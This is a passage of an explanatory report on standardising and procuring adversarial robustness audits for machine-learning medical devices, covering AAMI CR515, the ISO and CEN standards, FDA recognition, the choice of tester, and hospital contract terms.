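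Even a disclosure rule would have to specify a minimum set of attacks and a common format for the results, or reviewers couldn't compare one maker's report with another's.

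## Who could standardise the audit or demand it when buying

A standards body could write a complete adversarial test for medical devices, and buyers could require it without waiting for a regulator. The main documents available in 2026 identify adversarial examples as a threat or describe ways to measure robustness, but none appears to set out such a test.

A complete test would specify the attacks, the perturbation and query budgets, the number of cases and the pass mark, and the last two have to be chosen together. Suppose a standards committee wants a service with a true attack success rate (ASR) of 5% to pass no more than one time in 20. It could require 59 confirmed melanomas with no successful attacks, or 181 with at most four. A service with a true ASR of 2% would pass the smaller test about 30% of the time and the larger one about 70%. A maker with few confirmed melanomas could take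 the smaller test and accept a higher risk of failing, but would have to choose before seeing any results.

Attacks and budgets are harder to standardise across products. For example, a limit on pixel changes doesn't apply to a triage service that reads referral letters, and a query budget hardly applies to an attack that uses a sticker on a camera.

### CR515, an American list of threats

The document closest to the subject is CR515, *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025). Its publisher is the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American organisation that writes standards for medical equipment. According to *AAMI CR515:2025*, a summary from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), CR515 covers only threats that are unique to machine learning or that affect it differently. It supplements AAMI SW96,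 a standard on managing the security risks of medical devices.

CR515 lists 15 types of threat, according to Hogan Lovells. They include:

- poisoning of the training data or the model's parameters
- adversarial evasion, or the use of adversarial examples
- model inversion and membership inference, which extract training data or reveal whether a particular patient's record was in it
- attacks on output integrity, in which someone tampers with the model's predictions
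- supply chain attacks, which use a compromised software library or other outside component

A black-box robustness audit mainly tests for evasion. A maker could therefore thoroughly address most of CR515's list and still know little about how its product responds to an edited image.

Shared names for these threats are useful because people in the field confuse them. TechNation describes an example that alarmed Pat Baird of Philips, who later co-chaired the committee behind CR515. Someone had changed 13 pixels in a photograph of a cat, and the software then labelled it a toaster. The article uses this to illustrate data poisoning, but changing a picture that a finished model reads is evasion. A maker could protect its training data perfectly and still sell a model that is vulnerable to evasion.

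Christian Espinosa, whose company Blue Goat Cyber sells security services to device makers, explains how to combine CR515 with SW96 (Espinosa, in *AAMI CR515:2025*). For the skin-lesion service, the maker would:

1. List what an attacker could target: the model, its weights, the training and test images, and the software that runs the model.
2. Go through CR515's threats for each item. For the running model, one entry would be a customer who edits a melanoma picture to get "benign".
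3. Use SW96 to score how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness and how badly a patient could be hurt.
4. Add defences and score the remaining risk.
5. Write any limits on later changes to the model into the predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

An audit would supply evidence for steps 3 and 4, where the maker might otherwise guess how easy the attack is. But a maker could complete all five steps without running an attack. The method's main benefit is making the threat harder to overlook. Espinosa observes that some submissions contain threat models that would be just as valid for a device with no AI model.

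Espinosa also argues that every retraining should prompt a review of the threat model. This is stricter than the FDA's general cybersecurity guidance, which treats many algorithm changes as unlikely to affect security.

Published descriptions of CR515 include no required attack, budget, sample size or pass mark. Eric Henry, a quality-compliance adviser, told Arnett, chief editor of *24x7*, that it contains a valuable list of considerations but doesn't make clear how they fit into makers' existing design controls. He expects readers to interpret it in different ways. AAMI (2026) says its committee issued a "consensus report" because new threats were emerging fast and such a report is quicker to produce than a standard. AAMI's vice-president of standards told Arnett that the organisation had no immediate plans to turn CR515 into a full standard, though it might need to develop the document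 further.

### What FDA recognition obliges a maker to do

The FDA entered CR515 in its database of recognised standards on 22 December 2025 and announced the decision on 19 February 2026 in *Modifications to the List of Recognized Standards* (2026). Recognition lets a maker declare that its device conforms to the document and use that declaration to meet part of the requirements for a submission, but it doesn't oblige the maker to use the document.

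FDA's *Appropriate Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards in Premarket Submissions for Medical Devices* (2018) explains that using these standards is voluntary, but a maker who declares conformity to one must meet every requirement the agency has recognised in it. Falsifying a declaration is illegal. The maker doesn't have to submit its test data with the declaration, but must keep the data in case the FDA asks for them. It may run the tests itself or hire a laboratory. If it hires one, the FDA recommends that it name the laboratory and any accreditations. The FDA also recommends testing the final finished device and asks makers to justify any difference between that device and the one they tested.

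These rules would suit an adversarial test well. If a recognised standard required a named attack on 181 melanomas with at most four failures, a maker who declared conformity would make a specific promise that the FDA could check. CR515 appears to contain no such requirement. A reviewer could learn from a truthful declaration of conformity to it that the maker had considered evasion, but not how often an attack works.

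Recognition may still change what reviewers ask. Henry told Arnett that he had seen wording from officially optional standards copied into FDA deficiency letters and inspection findings. He expects that makers will have to show they have worked CR515's considerations into their quality systems and design files. This prediction goes further than the FDA's formal position and is based on one adviser's experience, but it is consistent with Hogan Lovells' report that the agency is asking more questions about AI security.

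### International and European standards

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Tamponi and colleagues describe Part 1 as an overview of three approaches. Statistical methods measure how far performance falls under changed inputs, formal methods prove mathematically that it can't fall too far, and empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement.

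Part 2 covers how to choose, apply and manage formal methods, according to its scope in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*. A successful proof is stronger evidence than a failed attack because it covers every change within the stated limit. But formal methods usually need the model's weights, so a black-box auditor can't apply them. Part 3 would be more useful to that auditor because it should cover ways to assess adversarial robustness. It was still in preparation when Tamponi and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they doubted that one document could be specific enough for every use.

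NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives auditors common terms for writing a threat model that others will understand, but it doesn't set a budget, a sample size or a pass mark for a medical product.

European standards could have the most legal effect. Article 15 of the AI Act requires defences against adversarial examples where appropriate, and a maker who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirement it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). If the standard accepted a weak test, products that a better attack could easily fool would be presumed to comply.

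JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing these standards. Its draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, appeared in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)), and the German standards body, DIN, accepted public comments until 15 July (DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026)). According to DIN's project page, the draft covers adversarial examples and is meant to provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure adequately achieves a security goal. Such criteria could include a limit on ASR, but a document for AI systems in general is unlikely to contain one for melanoma photographs.

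A separate European standard on robustness is much further from completion. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the project began on 4 August 2026. Tamponi and colleagues note that the original deadline for the AI Act standards was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to speed up the work, and their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. One published standard covers makers' quality management systems, so a maker may be able to follow an official standard for its paperwork long before one exists for its robustness tests.

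The table shows how much of a complete test each document appears to supply.

| Document | Attacks | Budgets, sample size and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| **CR515** | Lists evasion among 15 threats | None in published descriptions |
| **ISO/IEC 24029, Part 1** | Surveys ways to assess robustness | No single test |
| **ISO/IEC 24029, Part 2** | Uses proofs instead of attacks | The user chooses the property to prove |
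| **ISO/IEC 24029, Part 3** | Expected to cover adversarial robustness | Uncertain |
| **NIST taxonomy** | Classifies attacks | None |
| **prEN 18282 (draft)** | Includes adversarial examples in its scope | Promises criteria, but the scope gives no figures |
| **European robustness standard** | In early development | In early development |

### One protocol or many

The best reason to fix a single protocol is that buyers could compare products tested under the same conditions. In the invented results for the skin-lesion service, attacks succeeded on 4.0% of melanomas with 2-step edits and 1,000 queries, and also with 4-step edits and 100 queries. If a competitor reported 4.0% with 4-step edits and 1,000 queries, a buyer comparing only the headline figures would call the two products equal, even though attacks on the first service succeeded on 16.0% of melanomas under the competitor's conditions.

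A standard protocol would stop makers from choosing a convenient attack, and laboratories could reuse the same software and training for every product. But it may test the wrong attack for some products. A protocol designed for edited files would miss the sticker that fooled three skin apps. Testing with stickers would be pointless for a service that receives scans directly from a hospital archive.

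Tamponi and colleagues defend task-specific standards by comparing two studies of medical image classifiers. In the first, researchers tried six attacks at three strengths each on kidney cancer slides and measured the attack success rate (ASR). In the second, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both groups also compared their models' AUROC before and after the attacks or the switch to US X-rays.

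The comparison shows that researchers use very different tests for similar tasks, but each system may have needed other tests too. Someone could also edit a tuberculosis film, and a kidney cancer classifier could also fail at a new hospital. If task-specific standards were based on the tests researchers have already used, they could leave out an attack just because nobody had tried it on that task.

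A maker could also train its model against the exact attacks in a known, fixed protocol and pass without becoming robust to other attacks. Task-specific tests make this harder, but they offer less protection if each maker can help choose its own test.

The study by Owotogbe and colleagues supports both sides. Of the 43 requirements they drew from 74 publications, one is for standardised metrics, so that results are comparable between systems. Another is for changes, thresholds and tests that suit the risks in each field. The 128 practitioners rated each requirement separately and did not have to choose between these two, so the study does not settle the argument.

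Forty-one of the 43 requirements received what the researchers call strong support, meaning a median rating of at least 4 out of 5 and agreement from at least 75% of respondents. At least 60% agreed with the other two. Goals such as independence and clear documentation are easy to agree with, and a list in which almost every requirement has strong support is of limited help to a hospital that can afford only part of an audit. The researchers added a 44th requirement after the survey, so it has no ratings.

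Nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit, so a standards committee should test any protocol before setting a pass mark. Several laboratories could independently audit the same frozen service. If they reported attack success rates of, say, 3%, 4% and 11%, the result would depend too much on the laboratory, and the committee would need to specify the attacks or settings more tightly.

Tamponi and colleagues propose general standards for shared principles and terms, with more detailed standards for each field. A public collection of recommended tests would accompany the standards, and makers could add methods and share experience between official updates. This would help standards keep up with new attacks, but makers have an interest in recommending tests that their own products pass. Independent researchers should therefore be able to challenge an entry, and a committee should check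 that a proposed attack can fool a model known to be weak.

For image classifiers, a reasonable compromise would have three parts:

- a fixed core of several public attacks, with the same budgets and report format for every product
- a test that fits the product's use, such as a camera sticker for a phone app or a forged referral letter for a triage service
- cases and attack variations that the maker doesn't see beforehand

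The fixed core would let buyers compare products, while the other two parts would make it harder to pass by preparing only for the core. The committee would have to update the core when stronger attacks appear and number each edition, so that nobody treats results from 2027 and 2029 as if they came from the same test.

### Who should run the test

The table compares possible testers. Its entries are judgements about typical arrangements, because no study has measured which tester finds the most failures in clinical AI.

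| Tester | Independence | Skill | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maker** | Low | Knows the product, but may lack attack experience | Complete | Low for each repeat |
| **Notified body** | Moderate, because the maker pays its fees | Knows device rules; skill in attacks may vary | Files, and the power to request tests | Fees for the maker |
| **Accredited laboratory** | Moderate, if the maker is the client | Can specialise in attacks | Whatever the contract allows | High at first, lower once tests are standard |
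| **Public test facility** | High, if it has no stake in the product | Can bring engineers and clinicians together | Needs the maker's agreement | Public money may cover part |
| **Hospital** | High before purchase, lower once it depends on the product | Knows its patients and workflow | Ordinary customer access | Staff time |

Accreditation would mean more once the standards bodies finish their work. An accreditation body checks that a laboratory can competently perform particular kinds of test, so general accreditation for software security doesn't show that the laboratory can attack a skin-photograph classifier.

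Commercial testers already exist. Espinosa states that Blue Goat Cyber's penetration tests send adversarial inputs to the deployed model. The company also helps prepare its clients' threat models and produces sections of their FDA submissions. This work may help it understand the product well, but it also gives the company a reason to find that its own advice worked. It advertises support for more than 275 FDA submissions without a cybersecurity rejection, which is evidence that it satisfies reviewers, not that the products resist attack. A buyer should ask whether the tester helped design the defences and whether its fee depends on the outcome.

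Small makers often lack confirmed cases, specialist readers and people who know how to run attacks. TEF-Health, an EU co-funded network of European test sites for health AI and robotics, could provide all three as a shared facility. It could also keep a hidden collection of test images and use it for many products. Each maker could save the images sent to its service, so the collection would gradually become less secret and TEF-Health would have to keep replacing the images.

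A maker is best placed to run frequent tests during development, with full access to its model. An outside laboratory or public facility can then attack the finished version, and the notified body can read the original report. Hospitals can check whether the result still applies to their equipment and workflow.

### What hospitals can ask

In *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (2024), Mercolli, Rominger and Shi argue that makers and hospitals share responsibility for robustness. They want makers to include a threat model in the definition of a device's scope and to give hospitals details of their robustness tests. They write that if a maker doesn't do this, the hospital has to assume the worst.

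One method used in radiotherapy is to score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. An invented example applies this method to an AI system that looks for tumours in PET/CT scans, which combine images of the body's structure and its chemical activity. Using a model of unknown robustness scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, twice the next-highest score in the process. If a second doctor's independent reading lowered the detection score from 10 to 4, the total would fall to 96.

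A hospital can't convert an attack success rate directly into the first score, because the frequency of failures also depends on the share of scans that attackers alter, which is unknown. Mercolli and colleagues' score of 3 assumes no deliberate attack. The audit result is more useful for deciding whether the hospital needs the second reading.

Hospitals already have documents in which they could look for this evidence. Henry recommends checking the maker's threat model and its list of software components, and asking for the Manufacturer Disclosure Statement for Medical Device Security, a form that many hospitals use to compare suppliers. He suggests several questions for makers that claim to have considered CR515. Each can lead to a more specific one about robustness:

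- Which threats did the maker model? Do they include edited images, and what can the attacker see and change?
- What did the maker assume about inputs? Did it assume that every file arrives unaltered?
- What does the service log? Would staff notice 1,000 nearly identical uploads?
- How does the maker test updates? Does it attack each new version before release?
- What happens if the model's behaviour changes after an update? Can the hospital go back to the old version?

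Henry doesn't expect the FDA's recognition of CR515 to put inspection pressure on hospitals, because the agency doesn't normally inspect them. A hospital has to adopt these questions as its own policy.

The larger purchasing and accreditation schemes could make these audits routine. In England, NHS bodies use the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria when they buy digital products. In the first version, from 2021, the NHS asked suppliers for a summary of an external penetration test from the previous 12 months. It could also ask them to state whether that test covered the model's answers and, if so, to attach the attack success rate and attack budgets.

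In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers seven main subjects, including data security, quality monitoring and the reporting of safety events. Adversarial testing is not one of them, although it would fit under security or risk assessment. A hospital that wants such testing should therefore require it in the contract.

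### Terms for the contract

A hospital has the most influence before it signs. The time limits in the table are examples.

| Term | What the contract could provide |
|---|---|
| **Permission to test** | The hospital or its chosen auditor may send altered inputs at an agreed rate, and the maker obtains any consent it needs from its cloud provider |
| **Test endpoint** | The maker provides a separate copy with the same model, image processing and cutoffs as the live service, and records the version with every answer |
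| **Disclosure** | The hospital receives the full report, including failed runs, and may share the results with regulators and other hospitals |
| **Retesting** | The maker gives 30 days' notice of changes to the model or image processing and supplies new results before the update reaches patients |
| **Remedy** | If the service exceeds the agreed ASR, the maker has 90 days to repair it, and the hospital may restrict its use or leave without a penalty |

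A separate endpoint keeps altered images out of patient records and lets the auditor test without slowing clinical work. But the maker could run an older or better-protected version on it. The hospital can check this by sending the same 20 original and 20 edited images to both the test endpoint and the live service, under test identities that clinicians will recognise. If outputs differ between the two more often than they do when the same images are sent repeatedly to one endpoint, the maker has to explain why.

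Buyers can easily overlook a contract clause that lets them share audit results. Without one, several hospitals could each pay to discover the same weakness, and another could buy the product without hearing about it. The clause can still require coordinated disclosure, so that the maker has time to fix the fault before the results are shared more widely.

A retesting clause also needs an exception for urgent repairs. If the maker finds that strangers can read patient records, it shouldn't have to wait for an adversarial audit before fixing that. The contract could let the maker install the repair immediately and deliver the new robustness results within 30 days.

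### A small hospital and a national purchaser

Most of an audit's cost doesn't depend on how many hospitals use its result, so a national purchaser is better placed to demand one than a small hospital is. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit of the chest X-ray service costs $60,000 and a small hospital pays $20,000 a year for the service. The audit would cost as much as three years of use, and the maker has little reason to pay for it to keep one small customer. If a national purchaser buys the service for 100 such hospitals, the same audit costs $600 per hospital, or 3% of a year's fee.

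A small hospital can more realistically ask for an existing audit report. It can then check that the report covers the version on offer and that the threat model fits how the hospital will use the product. For example, an audit of a service that shows only labels is weak evidence about the same model in a product that also shows probabilities.

The hospital can also run a small check of its own by uploading 60 films with confirmed diagnoses, each one unchanged, recompressed, slightly cropped and slightly brightened. The 240 uploads would take ten hours at 2.5 minutes each. If the answers often change, the hospital has found a reliability problem that could affect patients even without an attacker. A determined attacker might still succeed even if the answers rarely change, because the check doesn't search for alterations that would fool the system.

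If the maker refuses to share any results, a small hospital can join a purchasing group, choose another product or limit how it uses the service. For instance, it could use the service only as a second opinion, so that a false "no finding" never moves a film down the reading list.

A national purchaser can require the test in its invitation to suppliers. It can appoint the laboratory, supply hidden cases from many hospitals, require the same report from every bidder and publish the results. Makers that refused joint studies with researchers would find it harder to refuse a customer that represents a large part of their market. Hospitals in other countries could also benefit, as long as the maker sells them the same version.

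A large buyer's mistakes also spread further. If it requires testing against only one weak attack, every supplier will prepare for that attack, and hospitals may trust a pass more than they should. A demanding test could exclude small companies that can't afford to fail once and try again. The buyer could pay for the first audit and require suppliers only to disclose the results in the first round of contracts. By the next round, it would have comparable results from several products, which would help it set a pass mark that suppliers can meet but that still excludes the weakest products.
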